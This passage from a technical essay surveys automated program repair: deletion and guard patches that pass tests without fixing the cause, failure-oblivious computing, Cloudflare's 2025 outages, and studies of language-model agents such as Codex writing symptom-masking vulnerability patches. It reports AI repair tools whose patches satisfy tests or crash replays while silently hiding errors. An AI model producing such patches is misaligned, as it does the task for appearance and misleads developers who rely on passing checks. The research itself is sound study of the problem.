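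The bans barely changed the number of bugs the tools fixed correctly. GenProg went from 3 correct patches to 2, and SPR from 12 to 13. GenProg lost one because the right fix for a PHP bug was to delete an `if` statement. GenProg produced the same patch as before for 26 bugs, and SPR for 42. Where the bans changed the result, the tool usually produced a different wrong patch. The new patch often removed less functionality than the original, as it did for 19 bugs with GenProg and 10 with SPR. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports a similar drop in the number of plausible patches for a Java version of GenProg, from 67 to 29 across 14 bugs.

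Tan and colleagues also tried forbidding GenProg from deleting anything. The tool sometimes inserted an early `return` instead, which skipped many lines and so had much the same effect as deleting them. A list of forbidden edits can block correct fixes too. The ban on early returns would reject the `can_read` patch that treats a null as "no restrictions", but also the root-cause fix, which contains the same two lines. The list would still allow the catch-all handler, because it was made for C, which has no exceptions.

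### Deleting one statement at a time, in 2026

The tests in these benchmarks are old, so the problem may not persist in Defects4J, the benchmark that researchers use most for Java. Version 2.0 contains 835 bugs from 17 open-source projects. Krafczyk and Schmid (2026), in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, excluded 180 of them because the code didn't compile in their setup or the tests gave inconsistent results. While developing their own repair tools, they had noticed that statement deletion was "surprisingly prominent" among the variants that passed. They give no count, but they designed an experiment to investigate this observation.

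For each of the remaining 655 bugs, they deleted one suspicious statement, ran the tests, put the statement back and tried the next. They stopped after 300 statements or three hours. For 69 bugs, at least one deletion made every test pass. They then read the developers' fixes and found that 10 of the 69 consisted only of deletions. That leaves 59 bugs, or 9.0% of the 655, for which a one-statement deletion passes the tests but is very likely wrong. Three runs gave identical results.

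One of the 59 is in Commons CLI, a library that prints help text for command-line programs. The code printed the name of an option's argument in angle brackets whenever the name wasn't null, so it printed empty brackets when the name was an empty string. The developers changed the condition to exclude empty names. The deletion that passes the tests removes the line that prints the name, so the help text never shows an argument name, and no test checks for one. Krafczyk and Schmid had seen a repair tool produce the same patch.

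The 9.0% is the share of bugs that could receive such a patch. It doesn't measure how often a given tool would choose one. It is also a minimum, because Krafczyk and Schmid tried only single deletions and a limited number of statements. These bugs affect published scores more than the 9.0% suggests. jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, had 49 reported fixes on an earlier release of Defects4J, 31 of them for bugs that Krafczyk and Schmid consider usable. When they removed the 20 bugs that a wrong deletion can "fix", only 19 of the 31 were left.

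### Language models and the same filter

None of these rates carries over to language models. A model can read the bug report and writes changes that resemble the ones people make, so it should propose correct patches more often than a tool that shuffles statements. Conditions that are always false should also be rare. The way patches are checked has changed less. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, describes a typical pipeline that still finds the fault, generates a patch, and validates it by compiling the code and running tests or other analyses. It calls patches that suppress symptoms a persistent risk but doesn't estimate how common they are.

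Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, assembled test-passing patches for Defects4J bugs from ten older tools and from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained for repair. Of the 819 patches from the older tools, 129 (16%) were correct, compared with 63 of the 170 from RepairLLaMA (37%). The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different numbers of bugs and come from different experiments, but most of the patches in both sets were wrong.

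Tests can be an even weaker filter when a model also writes them, which is common because new bug reports seldom include a test. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues found that 21.8% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed model-written tests failed the project's own tests, as did 33.0% of the GPT-4o patches. When Claude revised patches that had failed the model-written tests, 22 more passed them, but 14 of those failed the project's tests. Both models are several generations old, and the failures include every kind of mistake, not just error suppression.

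Language models seem to avoid deletion, the older tools' characteristic shortcut. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared model patches with the developers' own on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects. In 29.0% of the patches that passed, the model kept code that the developers had removed and put a condition or a bypass around it. The researchers call this pattern Guard-and-Go. They also took 34 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developers' fix and added a check that the old code was gone. With that check, the success rate of four 2026 models fell from 63.2% to 41.9%.

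Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that keeping the old code isn't necessarily a mistake, and they didn't count how many of the guards hide an error. But a ban on deletions wouldn't prevent these patches, and Kali would poorly imitate the models that write them. The guard patch for `can_read` is a closer match.

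## Experiments and incidents that favor continuing after an error

Skipping an operation that would fail is sometimes the right response. Researchers have built systems that do this while a program is running, and have compared the results with those of stopping the program. Most of these systems don't change the source code, but a program that skips an operation or substitutes a made-up value at run time behaves much as it would after a masking patch. The experiments therefore help show when such a patch does little harm.

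### Failure-oblivious computing

A C program can write past the end of a buffer, a block of memory that holds data, and overwrite whatever lies next to it. That may include the call stack, which records where each function should return, and an attacker who controls the excess data can use it to run code of their choice. Some C compilers insert a check before each memory access that stops the program if the access is out of bounds.

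*Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a compiler that adds the same checks but lets the program continue. The program discards out-of-bounds writes and invents values for out-of-bounds reads. The invented values run through the small integers, with 0 and 1 the most frequent. Always returning zero would have been simpler, but it could hang the file manager Midnight Commander, which has a loop that can run past the end of a buffer and keep reading until it finds a slash.

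They compiled each of five widely used programs with an ordinary compiler, with one whose checks stop the program, and with their own. They gave each version an input that triggers a known memory error. The ordinary versions corrupted their own memory, which in Sendmail apparently allowed an attacker to run code. The last column compares the speed of the continuing and ordinary versions on normal work.

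| Program | Trigger | Version that stops | Version that continues | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine (mail reader) | Sender's name with many special characters | Exits while loading the mailbox | Shortens the name in the message list | 1.3 to 8.1 times |
| Apache (web server) | Address that a rewrite rule splits into more than ten pieces | Loses one process and replaces it | Serves the right page | 1.03 to 1.06 times |
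| Sendmail (mail server) | Crafted mail address | Exits at startup, even without an attack | Rejects the address | 3.6 to 3.9 times |
| Midnight Commander | Archive with several symbolic links | Exits | Shows the link as broken | 1.1 to 1.8 times |
| Mutt (mail reader) | Folder name that grows when converted | Exits before the user sees anything | Reports that the folder doesn't exist | 1.4 to 3.6 times |

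In Apache, the discarded data was useless. The buffer holds the positions of ten pieces of a web address, and rewrite rules refer to each piece by a single digit, so no rule could refer to an eleventh. Sendmail kept working because its next step was to check the length of the address, and the existing code rejected the attack as ordinary bad input.

Stopping worked badly in most of these programs, and restarting wouldn't have helped. One bad message in the mailbox made Pine exit every time it started, so the user couldn't read any mail until they had removed the message with another program. Sendmail commits a memory error every time it wakes up to check for work, so the version that stops never ran. A blank line in Midnight Commander's configuration file was enough to disable it. Apache was the exception because it replaces dead processes automatically, but when the researchers flooded the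 server with attack requests, the continuing version still served a normal visitor about 5.7 times as fast as the one that stops.

The slowdowns were less noticeable than the ratios suggest. Pine took 8.1 times as long to open the window for a new message, but that was still only 3.1 milliseconds, up from 0.4. Rinard and colleagues also used the programs for real work. Their project's web site ran on the continuing version of Apache for nine months, with about 400 outside requests a day, and Sendmail handled hundreds of thousands of messages between repeated attacks over several days. They noticed nothing wrong with the web site, and no visitor complained. This is good evidence that the programs stayed up, but weaker evidence against silent failures, which users may not notice.

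The compiler can log each memory error, in which case continuing isn't error suppression. But the log is optional, and the paper states that "hiding errors is one of the primary goals of this research".

### Recovery shepherding

Ten years later, Long, Sidiroglou-Douskos and Rinard, in *Automatic Runtime Error Repair and Containment via Recovery Shepherding*, applied the idea to division by zero and to null dereferences, in which a program uses a null as if it pointed to real data. Their system, RCV, needs no source code. It waits until one of these errors occurs and then follows fixed rules:

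- A division by zero gives zero.
- A read through a null gives zero.
- The program discards a write through a null.
- The program skips a call through a null and takes zero as the result.
- If the same instruction fails more than five times in a row, the program leaves the loop.

An invented zero could end up in a saved file or reach another program. RCV therefore tracks every value that the zero influences. Until the program has overwritten or released all of them, RCV blocks writes to disk and most messages to other programs, though the program can still draw on the screen. This tracking made a set of benchmark programs about 80 times slower, but it runs only during a recovery. Outside recovery, RCV slowed programs down by less than 1%. For 13 of the 18 errors in the experiment, RCV confirmed in under a minute that all the effects were gone.

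Long and colleagues took the 18 errors from CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities. They used every null dereference and division by zero from January 2011 to March 2013 that they could reproduce with a publicly available input. The seven affected programs included the Chromium browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the PHP interpreter. With RCV, the programs survived 17 of the 18 errors.

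Survival alone would be weak evidence, so the people who built RCV also read the source code to compare its behavior with that of the developers' patches on all possible inputs. For 9 errors the results would always be identical, and for 2 they would differ only in the error messages. For 3 more the results could differ but both would be acceptable, and for another 3 the difference might matter. The remaining error couldn't be compared because the program's source wasn't available. This comparison is much stricter than passing a test, but it depends on their judgment.

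RCV's results matched the developers' patches because both usually skipped the piece of input that caused the error. RCV's rules skipped it for 14 of the 18 errors, and for 12 the developers' patch skipped it too, usually because it was malformed. The defect was often a missing check, so a guard that skipped the operation fixed the root cause. In Chromium, for example, a web page with a bad link to a video made the browser exit, and the user lost unsaved work in every tab. With RCV, the page appeared with a black box in place of the video, as it did after the developers' patch.

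One of the three differing results shows how an invented value can mislead. A PHP function that converts text to a time ran out of memory. The proposed patch returns `false` to signal that the conversion failed, but RCV returned zero, which PHP treats as midnight on January 1, 1970. A program could have saved that date, because this test had too little memory to run the tracking and blocking. Blocking can also cause problems, as in the image editor GIMP, where it kept a plugin's error message from reaching the main program.

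The error that RCV didn't survive was in Wireshark, a network traffic analyzer. Wireshark had stored one kind of record and was reading it as another, which caused an assertion to fail and stop the program. RCV doesn't override assertions. When the researchers disabled them and set RCV to ignore invalid attempts to free memory, Wireshark kept running and read more packets than the patched version, which the researchers consider an improvement. But a program that misreads its own memory is also the standard example of one that should stop.

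### NPEfix

RCV always responds to a given error in the same way, whereas NPEfix, a tool for Java, tries many responses and turns the ones that work into source patches. *Dynamic Patch Generation for Null Pointer Exceptions using Metaprogramming* (Durieux, Cornu and colleagues, 2018) lists nine strategies for handling a null. The right-hand column shows what each strategy would do in the policy example if NPEfix worked on Python and applied that strategy to the line in `can_read` that crashes.

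| Strategy | Ben's request during an outage |
|---|---|
| Use another existing object, for this operation only | Depends on whose policy it is |
| Store another existing object in the variable | Depends on whose policy it is |
| Create a new object, for this operation only | Refused, because the new policy is empty |
| Store a new object in the variable | Refused, because the new policy is empty |
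| Skip the statement | Refused, because the function returns nothing |
| Return null | Refused |
| Return a new object | Refused if the new value is false |
| Return an existing object of the right type | Depends on the value |
| Return without a value | Doesn't apply, since the function must give an answer |

Most of these strategies keep Ben out, but they also lock Ana out. The strategies that reuse an object are riskier because they could check Ben against the policy of another document that he is allowed to read.

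NPEfix rewrites the program to contain all nine strategies, each behind a switch. It then runs the failing test repeatedly with different switches on and writes a patch for every run that passes. On 16 real null-pointer crashes from open-source Java projects, it tried 273 candidate patches, and 175 of them passed. Fourteen of the 16 bugs had at least one passing patch, though a single bug accounts for 65 of the 175. No bug took longer than three and a half minutes.

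Durieux and colleagues checked each patch only with the test that reproduced the crash, including any assertions in it, and they warn that passing patches may be wrong. One bug was in a function that sorts data points into clusters. When a point was extremely far away, the function found no nearest cluster and crashed on the null. All three passing patches silently leave the point out of the real clusters, so the user gets a result based on incomplete data. Another bug was in PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files, which crashed when a program searched for a form field in a document with no form. Returning null there correctly indicates that the field was not found.

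An earlier report on the tool, *NPEfix* (2015), describes using the strategies to keep a program running rather than to write patches. The strategies handled 10 of 11 real failures and 318 of 519 that the researchers had created by removing null checks from working code. A related experiment, *Exhaustive Exploration of the Failure-oblivious Computing Search Space* (2017), found 45 ways for a program to survive one null, so survival gives little guidance about which response is right.

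### The case for failing fast

Many programmers prefer to *fail fast*, which means stopping the program at the first sign of an error. They argue mainly that a failed operation proves one of the programmer's assumptions was false, so other data in the program may be wrong too. Stopping also makes the fault easier to find. If the clustering function crashes, the programmer knows which line to look at, but an odd result in a report three weeks later is hard to trace.

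Long and colleagues tested the first argument directly. If nulls usually resulted from deeper corruption, continuing should have led to more serious failures, but it seldom did. They attribute only two of the 18 errors to faulty logic or a misunderstanding of the problem, and most of the rest were small oversights. The sample probably favors this conclusion, though, because many of the errors came from malformed files and web pages, where skipping the bad part is usually correct.

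Both groups agree that continuing works best when the effects of an error disappear quickly. A mail server handles each message separately, so a mistake in one is unlikely to affect the next. Rinard and colleagues expect worse results in numerical programs, where one wrong value can spread through the whole calculation, as the missing data point could. Invented values are a poor fit for programs that keep accounts or decide who may log in, since a believable wrong answer there can do more harm than no answer. During development, the program may as well stop, because someone is available to fix the error and the output isn't in use yet.

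Rinard and colleagues also accept that their technique could make software worse over time, because developers who know that the system will absorb their errors may put less effort into removing them. They compare this to the bystander effect, in which people do less because they expect somebody else to step in. They suggest banning the technique during development.

When a program fails fast, another program can restart it. This works when the error is unlikely to recur, but not when the same input is still waiting, as Pine's bad message was. The Ariane 5 rocket had a similar problem in 1996. Shortly after launch, a number in its control software grew too large, and the exception handler shut the software down and switched to a backup. The backup hit the same error and shut down too, so the rocket went out of control and was destroyed. Long and colleagues point out that the program never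 used the number, and that inventing a value and continuing would have saved the mission, though this is easier to know in hindsight. The failure does show that failing fast requires a safe way to stop, which a rocket in flight doesn't have.

### Why a discarded write and a skipped permission check differ

Failure-oblivious computing discards out-of-bounds writes and lets the program continue. This can stop a buffer overflow attack, because the excess write is the attack. The technique is therefore fail-closed for each write, even though the program as a whole keeps running. A program that ignores a failed permission check also continues, but it carries out the operation the check should have blocked, which can let an attack succeed.

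A program that ignores a permission check leaves out the defense. Suppose the company's code for opening a document looked like this:

```python
def open_document(user, doc_id):
    policy = load_policy(doc_id)
    policy.require_reader(user)      # raises an error if not listed
    return documents[doc_id]
```

During an outage `policy` is `None`, so the third line crashes and Ben gets nothing. If the program skips that line, as NPEfix or RCV might, it runs the next one and gives him the document.

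An invented value can wrongly deny access or wrongly grant it. In most languages, zero counts as false. If the code checks whether Ben is on a list of permitted readers, an invented zero refuses him, but if it checks whether he is on a list of blocked users, the same zero lets him in. Saltzer and Schroeder's distinction between permission and exclusion applies here too. Neither the 2004 nor the 2014 experiment included an error in access-control code, so their good results don't extend to it.

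Rinard and colleagues suggest that administrators of protected programs might safely ignore patches for memory vulnerabilities. Five programs are too few to support that claim. Their bounds checks also treat a whole record as one unit, so a write that overflows one field into the next would still succeed.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare's servers pass traffic between websites and their visitors and filter out attacks. On November 18, 2025, they stopped delivering much of that traffic. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), traced the failure to a file used by its bot detector, which scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program.

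The file lists the traits the detector looks at, normally about 60, and Cloudflare replaces it every few minutes. That morning, a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows. The new file exceeded the software's limit of 200 traits. The code that checked the limit correctly returned an error, but its caller used `.unwrap()`, a Rust operation that takes the result if there is one and crashes if there is an error.

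Different parts of the network responded differently:

| Part of Cloudflare | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the traffic software | Crashed | Visitors saw an error page |
| Old version of the traffic software | Continued, with a score of zero for every request | Sites that block bots also blocked many real people; sites that ignore the score noticed nothing |
| Access, which controls logins to customers' applications | Refused new logins | Nobody whose login failed got into an application; existing sessions continued |
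| Email Security | Continued without one of its sources on senders' reputations | Mail arrived, with less accurate spam detection |

The old version continued with a fallback score of zero, which marked people as bots and turned them away, but this did less damage than the crash. For that reason, at 13:05, while engineers were still looking for the cause, they moved Access and a storage service back to an older version of the software.

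The crash also didn't lead the team straight to the defect, which is the benefit advocates of failing fast hope for. The error message that Prince reproduces shows an `.unwrap()` on an error value but doesn't include the file or the limit. Good and bad files alternated for a while, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team at first suspected an attack. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and most traffic was flowing again at 14:30.

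### What Cloudflare chose to fail open

A second outage on December 5 affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Engineers had switched off a set of test rules, and Lua code then tried to record the results of those rules and crashed on a nil, Lua's version of null. Skipping the failing statement would probably have been correct here, since there were no results to record.

In its report that day, Cloudflare (2025) promised "Fail-Open" error handling in the critical components that carry customers' traffic. If a configuration file was corrupt or too large, the system would log the error and then either return to a known good state or "pass traffic without scoring". Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. This plan is fail-open but doesn't suppress errors, because the system logs them.

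Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identified two places where the November failure should have stopped. The code that read the bad file should have used a set of validated defaults, although the bot detector would have lost some recent fine-tuning. When the detector failed, the software around it should have let requests through. The plan gives higher priority to releasing configuration changes gradually, so that a bad one affects only a small share of traffic.

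According to Cloudflare's 2026 report on the finished work, a service keeps its last good configuration if it can, which the company calls "fail stale". If it has none, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than no service. The bot detector is the only product named in the report as failing open. Failing stale resembles the patch to `can_read` that reused an old policy, but the risk is smaller because a bot detector with yesterday's settings is only slightly less accurate.

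In both outages, Cloudflare's own security checks kept engineers from the tools they needed. Cloudflare still calls keeping those tools behind authentication "the right thing to do", and it didn't propose letting people in when it can't verify who they are. Instead, it built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services and practiced using them with more than 200 people. It also planned to remove or bypass circular dependencies, such as the bot test on its customer login page, which had locked customers out when the test failed.

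Failing open has a drawback even for a bot detector, because automated traffic that a site meant to block can get in while scoring is off. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes rushing out a change to block a vulnerability as a tradeoff between security and reliability. Cloudflare had favored security in that tradeoff before both outages, while letting unscored traffic through favors reliability.

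Cloudflare has also banned `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts, and AI reviewers flag violations. The ban makes programmers deal with the error but doesn't ensure that they do it well. They could satisfy the wording of the rule with Rust's `.unwrap_or_default()`, which replaces an error with an empty or zero value and reports nothing.

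## Experiments with language models repairing crashes and vulnerabilities

Most evidence on how language models repair crashes comes from security bugs, because these come in a form that suits automation. A fuzzer, which feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, supplies an input that triggers the fault. A sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler adds to the program, stops the run at the first invalid memory access and prints the crash stack, which lists the functions running at that moment. The model gets the input, the crash stack and the source code, and the usual test of its patch is to replay the input. Benchmarks such as AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) designed for bugs that fuzzers find, start from such material.

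Masking patches pass such a replay easily, so the most useful studies are the ones in which somebody read the patches afterwards.

### Three readers for every passing patch

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque et al., 2026) compared four repair tools, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 178 vulnerabilities in 30 open-source C and C++ projects. About two thirds of the bugs were out-of-bounds memory accesses, and only 18 were null dereferences like the one in `can_read`. The two tools relevant here are Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, and Kumushi, which Wang and colleagues built to look for root causes.

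A patch counted as plausible if it compiled, stopped the crash when a script replayed the proof-of-concept input, and passed the project's tests. A fuzzer then altered the proof-of-concept input for 12 hours to find related inputs that still crashed the program.

| Tool | Failed to compile, replay or pass tests | Failed the fuzzing | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | 24 | 26 | 128 |
| LoopRepair | 173 | 1 | 4 |
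| Codex | 4 | 21 | 153 |
| Kumushi | 3 | 23 | 152 |

LoopRepair did badly mainly because the analysis engine it relies on gave usable output for only five of the bugs.

Wang and colleagues recruited eight graduate students with more than a year of experience in vulnerability research to review the 305 plausible patches from Codex and Kumushi. Three of them judged each patch after reproducing the crash and working out its cause themselves. They didn't know which tool had written the patch. They treated the developers' fix only as a reference, because developers also write symptom fixes. By majority vote, they classified 57 of the 305 patches (19%) as symptom fixes. These were 34 of the 153 patches from Codex (22%) and 23 of the 152 from Kumushi (15%).

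The researchers sorted the 57 patches into nine strategies. They didn't record whether each patch reported the error, so the last column is based on applying the definition of error suppression to their descriptions.

| Strategy | What the patch does | Codex | Kumushi | Error suppression? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-site guard | Adds a check right before the failing operation, while bad data keeps arriving | 13 | 7 | If the guard reports nothing |
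| Downstream guard | Protects one user of the faulty code and leaves the others exposed | 4 | 5 | If the guard reports nothing |
| Value masking | Clamps the bad value or swaps in a default, padding or a dummy object | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Corrupt-state tolerance | Copes with damaged data after the damage has happened | 4 | 4 | If it reports nothing |
| Trigger block | Blocks the one kind of input in the proof of concept | 3 | 0 | If it reports nothing |
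| Incomplete coverage | Repairs one route to the defect and misses another | 2 | 1 | No |
| Lifetime masking | Keeps an object in memory so that using it too late doesn't crash | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Wrong location | Changes code that didn't cause the crash | 1 | 1 | No |
| Ineffective guard | Adds a check that can't fire or that tests the wrong thing | 1 | 0 | No |

Eleven of the 57 are error suppression by definition, and another 40 may be, so the rate is between 4% and 17% of plausible patches. The range is wide because the first row includes crash-site guards whether or not they are silent. In the policy example, both the guard that lets Ben in and the patch that refuses him and writes a log entry would belong in that row.

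### One line, two patches

libxml2, a library that reads XML, keeps a pointer called `cur` to its place in the text and another called `base` to the start. When it halts after a fatal error, it points both at an empty string. The function that reads names doesn't allow for this. If it runs out of text, it steps back, loads more and steps forward again. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```c
if (c == 0) {                      // ran out of text
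    cur -= n;                      // step back
    load_more_text();
    if (state == ENDED)
        return NULL;
    cur += n;
    c = *cur;
}
```

After a halt there is nothing to step back over, so `cur` lands before `base`. The calling function then looks there for a colon, and the sanitizer stops the program. Codex fixed it by checking whether parsing has ended:

```c
if (c == 0) {
    if (state == ENDED)            // added
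        return NULL;
    cur -= n;
    load_more_text();
    if (state == ENDED) {
        cur = base;                // added
        return NULL;
    }
    cur += n;
    c = *cur;
}
```

Kumushi limited the step instead:

```c
if (c == 0) {
    back = min(n, cur - base);     // added: never pass the start
    cur -= back;
    load_more_text();
    if (state == ENDED)
        return NULL;
    cur += back;
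    c = *cur;
}
```

Wang and colleagues classify the Codex patch as corrupt-state tolerance because it works only if the program has already set the `ENDED` flag. If the parser halts and reaches the subtraction before the flag is set, `cur` still goes too far back. Kumushi's patch works regardless of the flag's value.

The distinction is subtle. Neither patch changes the function that halts the parser. Kumushi's patch is a clamp, which Wang and colleagues classify as value masking when it hides a bad value, and Kumushi's own instructions to the model are to reject invalid input rather than clamp it. The Codex patch fixes a symptom but hardly suppresses an error, since it conceals little from the caller. The function already returned `NULL` when parsing had ended.

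### Samples that don't fit

The libsndfile case is a clearer example of suppression. libsndfile reads audio files, including a compressed format that stores sound in blocks. After a short header, the decoder reads 4 bytes per channel on each pass, so the rest of the block must be a multiple of that amount. If a stereo file declares blocks of 1,030 bytes, the header takes 8 and leaves 1,022, which is enough for 127 passes of 8 bytes with 6 bytes left over. The decoder starts another pass anyway and can write past the end of its array of samples.

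Codex made the decoder skip any sample that doesn't fit:

```c
if (i < total)                     // added
    samples[i] = value;
```

Kumushi put a check in the code that sets up the decoder, before any decoding starts:

```c
payload = block_size - 4 * channels;
if (payload < 0 || payload % (4 * channels) != 0)
    return BAD_BLOCK_SIZE;         // added
```

The Codex patch closes the security hole by making the decoder discard the extra samples and continue, much as the failure-oblivious compiler of 2004 discarded out-of-bounds writes. A listener might prefer a damaged recording to an error message, but someone converting an archive of recordings would never learn that some files were malformed. Kumushi's patch instead returns an error code to the program that opened the file.

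In its reasoning log, Codex worked out the right check, which was that the payload should be divisible by 4 bytes per channel. It then read the encoder and several related functions, but its final patch kept only a minimum block size and the guards in the loop. Missing information doesn't explain the patch, at least in this case, because the model had already found the cause.

### How Kumushi looks for the cause

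In the policy example, `load_policy` has already returned by the time `can_read` crashes, so the function with the defect isn't on the crash stack.

Kumushi tries to find such functions before the model starts work. It fuzzes the original input for 12 hours to collect many inputs that crash the program, and records every function that runs in each case. It adds functions that handle the same data as the crashing line or that are a few calls away. It then scores each function by the evidence against it, after grouping related evidence into families:

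```
family score = min(cap, strongest weight + 0.25 × sum of the other weights)
total score  = 1 − (1 − first family score) × (1 − second family score) × ...
```

For example, when a program uses memory it has already released, a function on the crash stack scores 0.85. If the function also appears in the records of where the program reserved that memory (0.65) and released it (0.90), those two scores count as one family because they concern the same piece of memory. The cap reduces their combined score from 1.06 to 0.95. The function's total is then 1 − (1 − 0.85) × (1 − 0.95) = 0.9925. A function with only the memory evidence can't score above 0.95, so the ranking favors functions supported by separate kinds of evidence. The model receives the 20 highest-ranked functions with their source code.

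This design came from a trial in which PatchAgent failed all ten attempts at each of 24 bugs. For 9 of them, it never looked at the place the developers fixed. For another 9, it looked at the right line but edited something else. For the remaining 6, it stayed at the right line but never produced a working patch.

The ranking fails when no evidence links the crash to the defect. mruby, a Ruby interpreter, compiles a program into instructions and then runs them. In one bug, the compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had set the target of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of an instruction, and the interpreter misread everything after it. Kumushi added a guard where the interpreter crashed. Codex wrote a tool to display the compiled instructions, found that they were off by one byte, and repaired the compiler.

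### Why the automated checks saw no difference

Codex produced 153 plausible patches and Kumushi produced 152. Replay and fuzzing both check for crashes, so a guard that prevents the crash can pass both. In libsndfile, the fuzzer could run for another year without finding an input that makes the guarded loop write out of bounds. The project's tests could reveal the lost samples only if one of them used this exact kind of malformed file.

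The two tools produced 349 patches that passed every other check, and fuzzing rejected 44 of them. A more determined attacker finds more failures. In *P2Patch* (2026), a system that attacks patches after accepting them defeated the patches in 41% of runs. But these failed patches left the crash or the attack reachable, which a thorough masking patch does not.

The expert ratings are also uncertain. Pairs of raters agreed on 81% of the Codex patches and 86% of Kumushi's. Fleiss's kappa was 0.57 for Codex and 0.62 for Kumushi, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At that level of agreement, a different panel could easily have counted 50 or 65 symptom fixes instead of 57.

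The gap between the tools, 22% against 15%, isn't statistically significant (a test of two proportions gives p of about 0.11). Raters did show a significant preference for Kumushi when they compared the two tools' patches side by side for the 144 bugs that both had plausibly patched. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and called 37 even. If the tools were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.0065).

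Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as confirmation that Kumushi produces better patches. It is weaker evidence that Kumushi produces fewer symptom fixes, because raters also compared pairs of root-cause fixes on precision and pairs of symptom fixes on how many cases they covered. A paired test on the symptom labels alone would test the second claim directly, but the paper doesn't report one.

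The cause of the difference is also unclear. Kumushi's prompt includes the line "Do NOT fall back to symptom mitigation" and ranks a guard at the crash site as the last resort. Codex received no advice on the quality of fixes. Kumushi also used about four times as many tokens on a typical bug and cost $1.86, compared with $0.47 for Codex. The two code examples suggest that the ranking may have helped, but a few sentences of instruction may have helped too. Giving Codex the same instructions would be a cheap way to test their effect.

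### Editing where the program crashed

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.2, on an existing set of 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities. 97.3% of the patches passed a replay of the proof-of-concept input, and 81% changed a function on the crash stack. That is often the right place for a fix, but the developers had fixed 92 of the bugs elsewhere. For those bugs, 64% of the patches still edited the crash stack and passed.

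One of these bugs is also in mruby. The interpreter expects any call with 15 or more arguments to arrive with the arguments packed into an array. For one kind of assignment, the compiler miscounted and didn't pack them, so the interpreter treated an ordinary value as an array and read invalid memory. The agent's patch stops the crash by checking at that point whether the value is an array. But if the first argument is itself an array, the check passes, and the interpreter unpacks that array as though it were the whole argument list. The method then runs with the wrong arguments and returns an answer. The check also covers only one of several routines with this problem, and a similar assignment to an array still reads invalid memory.

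Shen and colleagues then built a harder benchmark of 213 vulnerabilities, all with the true fix outside the crash stack. The best three of 11 agents passed more than 97% of the replays, but only 75% to 82% with additional crashing inputs, and about half when the patched program also had to behave like a correctly fixed one on harmless inputs. The last drop includes every kind of changed behavior, and the benchmark selects for bugs for which a guard at the crash site is a likely patch, so the final figure doesn't estimate the pass rate for bugs in general.

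*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple agent on 534 Linux kernel crashes, with and without a tool it could use to check whether its latest edit stopped the crash. With Gemini 3 Pro, the tool raised the share of crashes resolved from 58% to 75%, but the share of patches equivalent to the developers' fix stayed at 15%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the extra successes come from suppression. That is likely, though their measure of equivalence excludes correct fixes with a different design, because the language model judging the patches accepts only those whose structure and logic exactly match the developers' patch. When they told the agent which files the developers had changed, resolved crashes fell from 75% to 69% while equivalent fixes rose from 15% to 17%, as one would expect if real repairs had replaced a few guards.

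The paper describes three common failures among patches that stop the crash. The agent may add an early return that skips the faulty code. It may make what the paper calls a silent error, setting a variable to a valid value when it should return an error code. Or it may stop the crash but leave related data inconsistent. The paper gives no counts for these failures.

### A guard that stops the program

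A guard at the crash site can end the program instead of letting it continue. In *CodeMechanic*, Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write only one kind of patch, a check that ends the program if a pointer is outside its block of memory. They present it as a temporary measure that turns a possible takeover into a crash while developers look for the cause. The restriction also prevents the model from changing the test program that feeds the vulnerable library instead of the library itself, as one existing repair agent did with a video decoder.

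On 101 real bugs, the approach produced 3.4 to 4.3 times as many patches equivalent to the developers' own as did two agents that could change any part of the code. This suggests that the developers' fix was often a bounds check too, so a guard at the crash site doesn't always fix only the symptom.

The paper's example guard calls `exit(0)`, which reports success. A script that runs the patched program on a thousand files and checks exit codes would count the files that triggered the guard as successes. The guard is fail-closed for memory safety because it stops the program, but it suppresses the error for anyone who relies on the exit code. Exiting with a nonzero code would fix this.

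### The 1Password study

The largest of the 2026 studies comes from 1Password, which sells security software. Its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarizes a paper published that August, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* The researchers chose six newly disclosed vulnerabilities, in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, and three other programs. Each needed changes in several places, and all were so recent that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training.

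GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, using nine prompts in three setups with 20 attempts at each combination. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. Of the 6,480 patches, the researchers discarded 400 because the model had looked up the published fix. The remaining 6,080 divide as follows:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
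| Fixed it but also changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

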